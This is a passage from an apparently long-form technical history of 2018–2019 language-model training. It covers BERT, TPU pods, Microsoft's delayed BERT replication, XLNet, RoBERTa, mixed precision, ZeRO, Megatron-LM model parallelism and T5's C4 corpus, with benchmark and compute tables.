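The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters and the same number of layers as GPT, because Devlin and colleagues wanted a close comparison between the two models. BERT-large has 24 layers. The table shows scores on five of the tests in GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and the average score across eight of them.

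| Test | Training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
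| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average of eight tests | | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

BERT also did well on SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. A combination of seven BERT-large models, also trained on a second set of questions, had an F1 score of 93.2, compared with 91.7 for the previous best system and 91.2 for people. SQuAD 2.0 is harder because some of its questions have no answer in the passage. A single BERT-large model scored 83.1 on it, compared with 78.0 for the previous best system and 89.5 for people.

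BERT-base was trained on more text than GPT and with new training tasks, so Devlin and colleagues trained another model of the same size on BERT's text, but from left to right and without the next-sentence task. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 82.1%, against 84.4% for BERT-base on the same questions. GPT had also scored 82.1% on a different set of MultiNLI questions, which suggests that the extra text did little for MultiNLI accuracy without the new tasks. On SQuAD the left-to-right model was much further behind BERT-base, with an F1 of 77.8 against 88.5, although adding an LSTM layer raised its score to 84.9.

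Devlin and colleagues also compared six versions of BERT and found that accuracy rose with size on all four tests they tried. On a paraphrase test with only 3,600 training examples, the score rose from 79.8% with three layers to 87.8% with 24. Researchers already knew that larger models helped with large datasets. It was less obvious that a model with hundreds of millions of parameters could learn more than a small one from a few thousand examples, and pre-training made that possible.

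### Four days on 64 chips

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-large on 16 four-chip Cloud TPUs. The run took four days and a million updates, each using 256 sequences of text. To save time on attention, they limited the sequences to 128 tokens for the first 90% of the updates and used the full 512 for the rest.

This makes the training compute uncertain. Devlin and colleagues counted 128,000 words in each batch and about 40 passes over the corpus, which would mean roughly 131 billion tokens. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences while the sequences were short, the total was only 43 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training BERT-large took between 1.0 and 3.1 petaflop/s-days, one to three times as much as GPT.

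A second-generation TPU chip could do 45 trillion operations a second, according to *Automatic Full Compilation of Julia Programs and ML Models to Cloud TPUs* (2018). At full speed, 64 of them could have done 11.5 petaflop/s-days of computation in four days, so the run used 9% to 27% of their capacity. Devlin and colleagues did not say which generation of chip they used. If it was the faster third generation, the percentage was lower.

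The run used 16 devices for 96 hours, which would have cost only about $12,300 at the $8 an hour that Google charged in 2019 for a third-generation device. Fine-tuning cost very little, since each of the paper's results took at most an hour on one device.

### A chip for multiplying matrices

Google started on its first TPU (tensor processing unit) in late 2013, as Jouppi (2025), one of its designers, recounted in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*. That chip could only run models already trained elsewhere. By late 2014 the team had realised that training was limiting the supply of new models, and it decided to build a training chip and a supercomputer that used many of them, because one chip would have needed months to train some of Google's models. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) describes designing training hardware as designing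 a whole computer system, in which the connections between chips matter as much as the chips themselves.

Google put the second generation, TPU v2, into service in 2017. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each v2 chip has two units that do only this. Each unit is a grid of 128 by 128 small circuits. Numbers enter at the edges and move from circuit to circuit in step, and each circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The chip can therefore fetch a number from memory once and use it more than a hundred times, which saves time and energy. Each of a grid's 16,384 circuits does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the grid does 32,768 operations per cycle. At about 700 million cycles a second, the chip's two grids reach a peak of 46 trillion operations a second. TPU v3, from 2018, has four grids and a faster clock,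 for a peak of 123 trillion.

The grids multiply 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones and need much smaller circuits. The standard 16-bit format uses 5 bits for the exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and 10 for the fraction, which sets its precision. Training involves many tiny corrections, and this format rounds the smallest to zero. Google's alternative, bfloat16, uses 8 bits for the exponent, as a 32-bit number does, and only 7 for the fraction. That leaves two or three significant digits, which was enough as long as the chip added the products in 32 bits. Google's software already stored numbers in this shortened form to save space, so models trained on the new chips gave the same results as before.

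### Why the chips need fast links

BERT-large was small enough to fit on one chip. Training stores about four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. At four bytes per number, BERT-large's 340 million parameters need 5.4 GB, and a v2 chip has 16 GB of memory. Google could therefore use data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the whole model and processes different text. Each update used 256 sequences split across 64 chips, so each chip processed four.

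The copies must stay identical, so after every update the chips have to combine the corrections each has worked out from its own text. For BERT-large, these are 340 million numbers, or 1.36 GB, and with the usual method each chip sends about twice that. A million updates in four days is about one every 0.35 seconds. A v2 chip has four links to its neighbours, each carrying 62 GB a second in either direction, so one link could send the 2.7 GB in 0.04 seconds. An ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet connection would need 2.2 seconds, more than six times as long as the whole update took. This fits Jouppi's claim that Google's links were 50 times as fast as Ethernet. He also said they cost a tenth as much, partly because many are just tracks on a circuit board or short copper cables.

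Engineers with slower networks could still train such a model by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them, but they would have had to write and test software to do this.

### Pods and the buildings around them

Google joined its chips into pods. Each chip in a pod has direct links to its neighbours in a grid, and the links at each edge wrap round to the opposite side. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for five generations, and the table shows the first two and the latest.

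| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2025 |
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit (trillion operations a second) | 46 | 123 | 2,307 |
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 32 GB | 192 GB |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Peak speed per pod, 16-bit (petaflop/s) | 12 | 126 | 21,300 |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid | Liquid |

BERT-large was trained on the equivalent of a quarter of a v2 pod. At 33% utilisation, OpenAI's usual assumption, a full v3 pod could have trained GPT in just over half an hour.

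Google cooled the v2 chips with air because they used less power than v3 chips and air cooling got them into service sooner. The v3 pod had four times as many chips in twice as many racks, and Google had to double the number of power supplies in each rack. Jouppi and colleagues put the pod's rated power at 5.6 times that of its predecessor, so each rack produced nearly three times as much heat. Google switched to water cooling, which meant running pipes to the racks. The racks also had to be side by side for the cables to reach, and the links that wrapped round the edges of the larger grid needed optical cables.

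Such tight connections made the pods awkward to install and share. Google could not use a v3 pod until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery held up the whole machine. A job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were idle. From TPU v4 onwards, optical switches let Google connect blocks of 64 chips from anywhere in the pod and use each block as soon as it was ready.

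When BERT's designers needed 64 linked chips for four days, they could use hardware that Google had begun investing in four years earlier for other reasons. Work on v2 was well under way by May 2016, a year before the transformer paper. In 2016, recommendation models, which Google used in advertising and search ranking, made up 61% of the work on its first TPU. Transformers accounted for 21% of Google's workload by early 2019 and 74% in 2026, yet according to Jouppi and colleagues, Ironwood still has the v2 chip's basic layout.

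### Six months at Microsoft

Microsoft had no such machine ready. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about why the company should take OpenAI seriously. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became public with long redactions as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

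Scott admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over game-playing programs. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Microsoft had the published template for BERT-large, but training it took about six months "because our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". He reckoned that Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into its products and start on larger models. He saw the effects in Google Search, where a measure of how well it answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail's "scarily good" auto-complete. When he looked into the gaps between the two companies, he became "very, very worried".

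The six-month delay is more credible than most claims in a pitch, because Scott was writing privately to people who could check it and it reflected poorly on his own company. It also shows how much a company needed beyond a published design to train a model. Google had released BERT's trained parameters, so Microsoft could use the model without training it. MT-DNN, which Microsoft researchers built on BERT, was among the leaders on GLUE in the summer of 2019. But a company that can only adapt someone else's model cannot make a larger one. The training run would have cost around $12,000 at cloud prices, so money for it can hardly have been the obstacle.

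Scott's diagnosis is harder to assess because, in the passages the court released, he did not explain which part of the infrastructure had failed, how many people had worked on the copy or what chips they had used. The trouble could have been slow networks, immature software, a shortage of GPUs or a queue for them. He also wrote that Microsoft had very good people in its search, vision and speech groups, but that the core deep-learning teams in those groups were small and their ambitions "constrained". He expected those teams to need time to learn to work at scale, even with more resources. Some of the six months may therefore have been due more to Microsoft's priorities than to its equipment.

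Scott's dates fit only with some rounding. Devlin and colleagues modelled BERT-base on GPT, which came out in June 2018, so Google is unlikely to have had BERT in that form much earlier. If Google had a six-month start and Microsoft then spent another six months, Microsoft must have begun around December 2018 and finished shortly before Scott wrote.

The released text contains no measurement to support the broader claim that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". The one case Scott described in detail adds up to a lag of about a year. He was also arguing for a deal, and a wide gap strengthened his case. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this", and Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following month. One executive's account cannot establish how far behind Microsoft was, let alone that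 other large companies were in the same position.

In July 2019, six weeks after Scott's email, Facebook researchers published a BERT-style model that they had trained on over a thousand Nvidia GPUs, without any TPUs.

### XLNet: a new design and ten times the text

By then BERT already had a successor, XLNet, which Carnegie Mellon University and Google released in June 2019. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) objected that BERT predicts each hidden word separately. If the program hides "New" and "York" in "New York is a city", BERT guesses each word from "is a city" without taking the other guess into account. XLNet predicts the hidden words one after another, so it can use "New" when it predicts "York". The order of prediction is random and changes from passage to passage, while the text stays in its normal order. Over many passages, XLNet therefore learns to predict each word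 from words on both sides. It also keeps a memory of the preceding stretch of text, as the earlier model Transformer-XL did.

Yang and colleagues first trained XLNet on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, with BERT's settings and a model of about the same size. XLNet beat BERT on all 11 measures they reported, but the margin depends heavily on the version of BERT. On SQuAD 2.0, XLNet's F1 of 87.8 is 6.0 points above the original BERT-large, but only 2.3 points above the best of the original and two variants. XLNet may also have had more training, because Yang and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, while BERT used shorter ones for most of its training.

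They then added news and web pages to make about 158 GB of text, roughly ten times as much as before, and trained on 512 TPU v3 chips, half a pod, for five and a half days. This took eleven times as many chip-hours as BERT-large and would have cost about $135,000 at $8 an hour per device. The lower estimate of $61,440 was for a shorter run in the paper's first version.

### RoBERTa: the old design, trained for longer

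XLNet's best results came from combining a new design with more text and more training. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington instead kept BERT's architecture and masked-word exercise and changed how the model was trained.

Liu and colleagues began with small tests at the size of BERT-base, and none of the changes made much difference by itself. BERT had seen each passage several times with the same words hidden, and choosing new words each time moved scores by less than half a point either way. Dropping the next-sentence exercise and filling each sequence with continuous text raised MultiNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%. Devlin and colleagues had found the exercise useful, but Liu and colleagues suspected that the earlier test had removed the exercise while keeping the paired passages that went with it. GPT-2's method of building a vocabulary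 from bytes did slightly worse on some tasks, but they adopted it because it could represent any text.

A batch of 256 sequences cannot keep 1,024 GPUs busy, because most of them would have nothing to process. Liu and colleagues raised the batch to 2,000 and then 8,000 sequences, and cut the number of updates to keep the total work the same. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same, at 84.7% with 256 sequences, 85.2% with 2,000 and 84.6% with 8,000. The larger batches also required far fewer exchanges between chips. In April 2019, You, Li and colleagues had already used batches of up to 32,000 sequences on a TPU v3 pod to cut BERT's training from three days to 76 minutes. Microsoft was probably still working on its copy at the time.

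Liu and colleagues trained the full-size model on Nvidia V100 GPUs, eight to a machine, with the machines joined by InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. They gathered 160 GB of text: BERT's original 16 GB, 76 GB of news articles, 31 GB of story-like web pages and 38 GB from an open recreation of WebText. They added the extra text and the longer training in separate steps.

| Model | Text | Updates | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MultiNLI (%) | SST-2 (%) |
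|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 1,000,000 | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer | 160 GB | 300,000 | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, longer still | 160 GB | 500,000 | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
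| XLNet, first version | 126 GB | 500,000 | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| XLNet, later version | 158 GB | 500,000 | 4 billion | 90.6 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

RoBERTa finished 7.6 points above BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, and 5.5 of those points came in the first step, before any new text was added. Liu and colleagues credited this gain to their design choices, since the text was the same. But in that step the model also processed about three times as many sequences, all full length, or three to ten times as many tokens. Some of the 5.5 points must come from this extra training, though the table doesn't show how many. The share is probably large, since the individual design changes had weak effects at the smaller model size.

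Ten times as much text added only 0.3 or 0.4 points on each test when the number of updates stayed fixed. In 100,000 updates the model processed about 420 billion tokens, or some 110 passes over the original text and 11 over the larger collection, so the extra repetition evidently did little harm. A further 400,000 updates on the larger collection added 1.7 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.9 on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues did not try the longer runs on the original 16 GB, so the new text may have mattered more in those runs, by giving the model more to learn. Even at the end, RoBERTa showed no sign of overfitting.

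The first 100,000 updates took about a day on 1,024 GPUs. At that pace the whole run would have taken five days, or 123,000 GPU-hours. The 6ND rule, applied to 355 million parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, gives about 52 petaflop/s-days of computing. That is at least 17 times as much as BERT-large used, and more than any of the estimates for GPT-2. GPT-2 had over four times as many parameters, but Facebook trained its medium-sized model for much longer.

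When it came out, RoBERTa matched or beat XLNet on most tests. It led the GLUE ranking by 88.5 to 88.4. On RACE, which uses English exams for Chinese schools, it scored 83.2%, compared with 81.7% for XLNet and 72.0% for BERT-large. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and questioned how much of the recent progress had come from new designs. They acknowledged that the other methods might also improve with more tuning.

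Yang and colleagues tested this in the later version of their paper by training XLNet with RoBERTa's settings. XLNet moved ahead again on most tests, with 85.4% on RACE and 90.6 on SQuAD 2.0, though RoBERTa kept narrow leads on two of the GLUE tasks. The new design therefore seemed to add 2.2 points on RACE and 1.2 on SQuAD 2.0, while better and longer training of the old design had added 11.2 and 7.6. The two teams used different text and did their own fine-tuning, which may partly explain the smaller differences. Neither paper tested a larger model. BERT-large, XLNet and RoBERTa all had 24 layers, and Liu and colleagues left bigger architectures to future work.

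## Megatron-LM and T5: one model spread over hundreds of chips

BERT-large, XLNet and RoBERTa each fit on a single chip, so engineers could speed up training by running copies on more chips. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was close to the limit of this method. In the autumn of 2019 Nvidia published a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Google published one with 11 billion. Both companies had to split each copy of their model across several chips.

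### A month's training in four hours

Nvidia had already shown how much copying the whole model onto many chips could speed up training. In 2017 OpenAI researchers had trained a recurrent network to predict Amazon product reviews one character at a time, and a single pass over about 40 GB of text took them a month. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the same network for three passes in about four hours, using 128 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs in 16 servers.

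At first, one pass took 74 hours on a single server with eight V100s using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Mixed precision cut this to 24 hours and freed enough memory to double the batch, which brought the time down to 17 hours. With all 128 GPUs, a pass took 1.2 hours.

Mixed precision means storing and multiplying numbers in 16 bits but adding up the products in 32. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second this way, but only 15.6 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the V100 uses the standard 16-bit format, which rounds very small numbers to zero. Many of the gradients, which measure how changing each parameter would alter the loss, are that small. Google had avoided this problem with bfloat16.

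Puri and colleagues solved this with loss scaling. They multiplied the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which made every gradient larger by the same factor and lifted the small ones into the range that 16 bits can represent. Afterwards they divided by the factor again and applied the corrections to a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. Their program finds the factor by trial. It starts high, and whenever a gradient becomes too large for 16 bits, it skips that update and halves the factor. Without loss scaling the network failed to train properly. With it, the network reached 1.108 bits per character, compared with 1.104 in 32-bit arithmetic. (Bits per character is the loss measured with logarithms to base 2, so lower is better.)

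In data parallelism the GPUs must average their gradients after every batch. Nvidia's GPUs did this in a ring, without a central server. Each GPU cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After one trip round the ring, each GPU has the complete total for one piece, and a second trip gives every GPU all the totals. Each GPU therefore sends about twice as much data as its gradients contain, however many GPUs are in the ring. With fast InfiniBand links between the servers, 128 GPUs processed text 109 times as fast as one, compared with 93 times without those links. The speedup rose to 121 times for a network with four times as many parameters, because each GPU had more arithmetic to do between exchanges.

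### Why very large batches can fail

Each GPU processed 256 sequences at a time, so 128 GPUs made a batch of 32,768, while OpenAI had used a batch of 128. One pass over the reviews allowed about 4,600 updates instead of more than a million, so each one had to change the parameters more. Researchers training image classifiers had achieved this by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the batch size. A more cautious rule raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

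With Nvidia's two largest batches, both rules made the updates so large that the loss stopped falling and the run failed. Training at OpenAI's original learning rate was stable but too slow, reaching only 1.380 bits per character after one pass, compared with 1.12 in OpenAI's run. Six times that rate gave 1.218. Training for three passes, with the rate falling more gradually, gave 1.132, still slightly worse than OpenAI's result.

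The faster training therefore used more computing. The three passes on 128 GPUs took 448 GPU-hours, while one pass on eight GPUs had taken 139 GPU-hours and reached a slightly better 1.117. Puri and colleagues estimated that one pass required about 20 exaflop, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 6ND rule gives nearly the same figure for a network of 90 million parameters and 40 billion characters.

### Sixteen bytes for every parameter

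Adding copies of a model does not help when the model is too large to fit on one chip. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) worked out what takes up memory when engineers combine mixed precision with Adam, a common method of updating parameters that keeps two running averages for each parameter.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
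| The master copy, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 |
| Running average of their variation | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters, such as GPT-2, takes up 3 GB when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, but 24 GB during training. The largest V100 has 32 GB of memory.

The chip must also store the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them. For 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, GPT-2's activations take up about 60 GB. Activation checkpointing reduces this to about 8 GB by keeping the results of only some layers and recalculating the others when the backward pass reaches them. This amounts to a second forward pass, which increases the arithmetic by a third, from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight.

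Together, the 24 GB and the 8 GB would fill a V100 and leave no room for temporary storage. Memory also becomes fragmented during training. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30% of the memory free, because no single free block was large enough. In their tests, ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters.

### How Megatron-LM divides a layer

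In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) divided every layer of the model among several GPUs. The difficulty with this form of model parallelism is splitting the matrices so that the GPUs seldom have to wait for one another.

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

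Z = GeLU(XA) × B

Suppose two GPUs share this work. If each took half the rows of A, each would have only part of every sum in XA. GeLU is not linear, so GeLU(a + b) differs from GeLU(a) + GeLU(b), and the GPUs would have to add their parts together before they could apply it. Shoeybi and colleagues instead cut A by columns. Each GPU then calculates half of the numbers in XA completely and can apply GeLU straight away:

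Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

They cut B by rows, so each GPU already has the rows that its half of Y needs:

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

The GPUs don't communicate until this point, when they add the two products so that both have the total. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce, and data parallelism also uses it to combine gradients.

Attention is easier to divide, because each layer already runs several independent sets of comparisons, called heads. The 8.3-billion-parameter model has 24 heads in each layer, so each of eight GPUs computes three. The GPUs again add their results after the last matrix. A whole layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, plus another two when checkpointing repeats the forward pass.

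Megatron-LM also splits the vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens across the eight GPUs. Collecting the scores for every token would mean sending about 51,000 numbers for each position in the text, so the GPUs combine their contributions to the loss instead, which takes far less communication. For small steps such as layer normalisation, every GPU repeats the same calculation, because this is faster than waiting for another GPU. Shoeybi and colleagues needed only a few extra operations to add all this to an existing program in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Earlier systems for model parallelism had required engineers to rewrite the model and use special compilers.

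### Why each copy stayed inside one server

The all-reduces carry a lot of data. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, each token's representation has 3,072 numbers, and each group of eight GPUs processed eight sequences of 1,024 tokens per update. One all-reduce therefore covers 25 million numbers, or 50 MB, and each GPU sends about twice that amount. Each of the 72 layers needs six all-reduces, so each GPU sends about 43 GB per update. Averaging the gradients with other copies of the model takes only about 4 GB.

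Nvidia used its DGX-2H servers, which have 16 GPUs each. GPUs in the same server exchange data at 300 GB a second, so sending 43 GB takes about 0.14 seconds. Between servers, the 16 GPUs share 100 GB a second, or about 6 GB a second each. Sending 43 GB at that rate would take about 7 seconds, while a whole update took 2.6 seconds. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore kept each copy of the model on eight GPUs in one server and used data parallelism across servers.

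Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a 40-billion-parameter Megatron model spread over two DGX-2 servers. Each V100 chip performed about 5 trillion operations a second, less than 5% of its peak.

### 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs

The largest Megatron-LM run used 64 copies of the model on 512 GPUs in 32 servers. Each copy was split across eight GPUs, so the 133 GB it needed for parameters, gradients and averages came to about 17 GB per GPU.

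As a baseline, Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on one GPU, which ran at 39 trillion operations a second, or 30% of its peak. At that rate, 512 GPUs would do 20 petaflop/s, but they sustained 15.1, a scaling efficiency of 76%. Another passage in the paper gives the efficiency as 74%.

The run made 300,000 updates and processed about 157 billion tokens. At the published speed of 2.1 days for each pass over the text, it took just over nine days, or 113,000 GPU-hours. The 6ND rule gives

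6 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (1.57 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP ≈ 91 petaflop/s-days

At 15.1 petaflop/s, the machine would have done about 139 petaflop/s-days of arithmetic in that time. Repeating the forward pass for checkpointing probably explains most of the difference. Utilisation was about 15% if we count only the operations the model itself required. Even so, Nvidia did about 1.75 times as much useful arithmetic as Facebook had done for RoBERTa, in slightly fewer hours on the same type of GPU.

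The training text came from Wikipedia, news sites, story-like web pages and an open copy of WebText, and totalled 174 GB after the researchers removed near-duplicates. They trained models of three sizes for the same number of updates and, like OpenAI, tested them without fine-tuning.

| Parameters | GPUs | Days per pass | WikiText-103 (perplexity) | LAMBADA (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 0.86 | 19.31 | 45.18 |
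| 2.5 billion | 128 | 2.27 | 12.76 | 61.73 |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 2.10 | 10.81 | 66.51 |
| Previous record | | | 15.79 | 63.24 |

GPT-2 scored 63.24% on LAMBADA with OpenAI's filter for common words, but only 52.66% without it. Shoeybi and colleagues describe no such filter, so their improvement on GPT-2 may be much larger than it appears from the 63.24% score. The perplexity record on WikiText-103 needs more caution, because up to 10.8% of the eight-word runs in the test set also appeared in the training text. However, the test set's overlap with WikiText-103's own training set is almost as high, at 9.1%, and the researchers had removed the test articles from their training text.

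The model wrote fluently but was no more reliable about facts. Given a passage about GPT-2, it continued with a false report that DeepMind had released a model called GPT-3 in December 2016.

Nvidia also tried the larger BERT that Facebook had left to future work. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse beyond about 340 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues fixed this by moving layer normalisation, as OpenAI had done in GPT-2. Accuracy on the RACE school exams then rose from 83.0% with 336 million parameters to 87.3% with 1.3 billion and 89.5% with 3.9 billion. Most of the gain came from size, though it depended on the design change. Even the model with 1.3 billion parameters beat RoBERTa and XLNet.

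### Pipelines and shared memory

Google's GPipe divides a model between layers instead of inside them. Each chip holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip, an approach called pipeline parallelism. Alone, this would leave all but one chip idle at any moment, so Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, split each batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the chips. With K chips and M micro-batches, each chip is idle for about (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time. For eight chips, that is 88% with one micro-batch and 18% with 32. In practice the loss was smaller, partly because chips could use some of the waiting time to recalculate activations. With 32 micro-batches, a transformer ran 3.5 times as fast on eight chips as on two. The gain was almost as large, at 3.3 times, on GPUs without fast links, because chips exchange data only where one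 group of layers meets the next. Huang and colleagues used GPipe to train a translation model with 6 billion parameters across 16 accelerators. But keeping a long pipeline full requires large batches, which can slow learning. GPipe also assumes that each layer fits on one accelerator, as *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) points out.

Microsoft developed a third approach, ZeRO, which keeps data parallelism but removes the duplication. In ordinary data parallelism, 64 GPUs store 64 identical sets of parameters, gradients and running averages, even though each GPU uses any one layer's parameters only briefly. A model with 7.5 billion parameters would need 120 GB on each GPU. Keeping only one sixty-fourth of the master parameters and running averages on each GPU reduces this to 31.4 GB. Dividing the gradients as well brings it to 16.6 GB,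 and dividing the 16-bit parameters brings it to 1.9 GB. The first two steps need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, because each GPU receives finished parameters instead of finished gradients. The last adds 50%, because the GPUs must fetch each layer's parameters just before using them. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 GPUs but take more than a year to train. Turing-NLG, which Microsoft announced in early 2020, had 17 billion parameters and was trained with ZeRO and Nvidia's Megatron software.

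### C4: filtering a month of the web

Google's 11-billion-parameter model, T5, also needed more text than earlier teams had collected. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, went back to Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected because so much of it was junk. They cleaned it with simple automatic rules:

- keep only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark and have at least three words
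- drop pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector is less than 99% sure are in English
- drop any page that contains a word from a public list of obscene words, the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code
- drop lines that mention Javascript, since most are warnings to switch it on
- keep only one copy of any three sentences that appear more than once

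The rules are crude because one listed word removes a whole page, whatever the context, and the bracket rule discards much writing about programming. But they didn't require anyone to read pages or vote on them. Common Crawl collected about 20 TB of text each month. From the April 2019 text, the language detector alone kept 6.1 TB and the full set of rules kept 745 GB, almost 19 times as much as WebText. Google named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and released it.

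Raffel and colleagues tested the filtering by training the same 220-million-parameter model on different collections of text. On GLUE it scored 83.3 with C4 and 81.5 with the unfiltered English text. With WebText's Reddit filter it scored 84.0, so selection by Reddit's users produced slightly better text than filtering by the rules. But the Reddit filter left only 2 GB of text from a month of Common Crawl, and 17 GB from a year.

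Training for long on a small collection means repeating its text, so the T5 researchers also measured the effect of repetition. Every version of the model was trained on 34 billion tokens, but some versions repeated a small part of C4 many times. Repeating the same text 64 times lowered the GLUE score by only 0.4 points, which fits Facebook's experience with RoBERTa. At 1,024 repeats the score fell to 79.6, and at 4,096 to 76.3. The planned run of a trillion tokens would have repeated the Reddit-based collection hundreds of times.

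### Changing one thing at a time

T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. For a translation, the input begins with the words "translate English to German:". For a classification task, the model writes out the name of the category. This let Raffel and colleagues compare many published methods by changing one thing at a time and keeping the rest of the model, text and settings the same. They trained the standard version ten times to see how much scores varied by chance. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points on GLUE and 0.4 on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

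The overall design made a large difference. The original transformer of 2017 has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. A model with this design, trained on a gap-filling exercise like BERT's, scored 83.3 on GLUE. A purely left-to-right model trained on next-word prediction, as GPT was, used about the same amount of computation and scored 73.8. The left-to-right model had half as many parameters, but an encoder-decoder model that matched its size by sharing parameters between the two parts still scored 82.8. These scores are for fine-tuned models, however, whereas GPT-2 had mainly been tested without fine-tuning.

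The details of the gap-filling exercise mattered much less. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the words gave scores within half a point of each other, and removing whole phrases instead of single words made little difference on GLUE. Raffel and colleagues suggested choosing among such variants by how much computing they required, and doubted that further variants would improve the results much. Their method could have missed changes that work only in combination, but testing every combination would have taken too much computing.

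### How to spend four times the compute

The T5 paper then considered how a researcher should use four times as much compute. The researcher could train the standard model of 220 million parameters for longer, use larger batches, train a larger model, or train four separate models and average their predictions.

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SQuAD (exact answers, %) | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) |
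|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| 4 × as many updates | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 × larger batch | 84.6 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 27.1 |
| 2 × larger model, 2 × as many updates | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 × larger model | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Average of 4 models | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

Every option helped, but increasing the model's size improved results more than longer training alone on all four tests. Making the model four times larger raised its SuperGLUE score by 6.7 points, twice the gain from giving the small model four times as many updates. Doubling both size and training worked about as well as making the model four times larger. Averaging four models gave the best translation results but barely improved the SuperGLUE score.

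The comparison covers only the computation used in training. A larger model also needs more computation each time someone fine-tunes or uses it, so Raffel and colleagues noted that training a small model for longer can be the better choice if many people will use it.

### Eleven billion parameters

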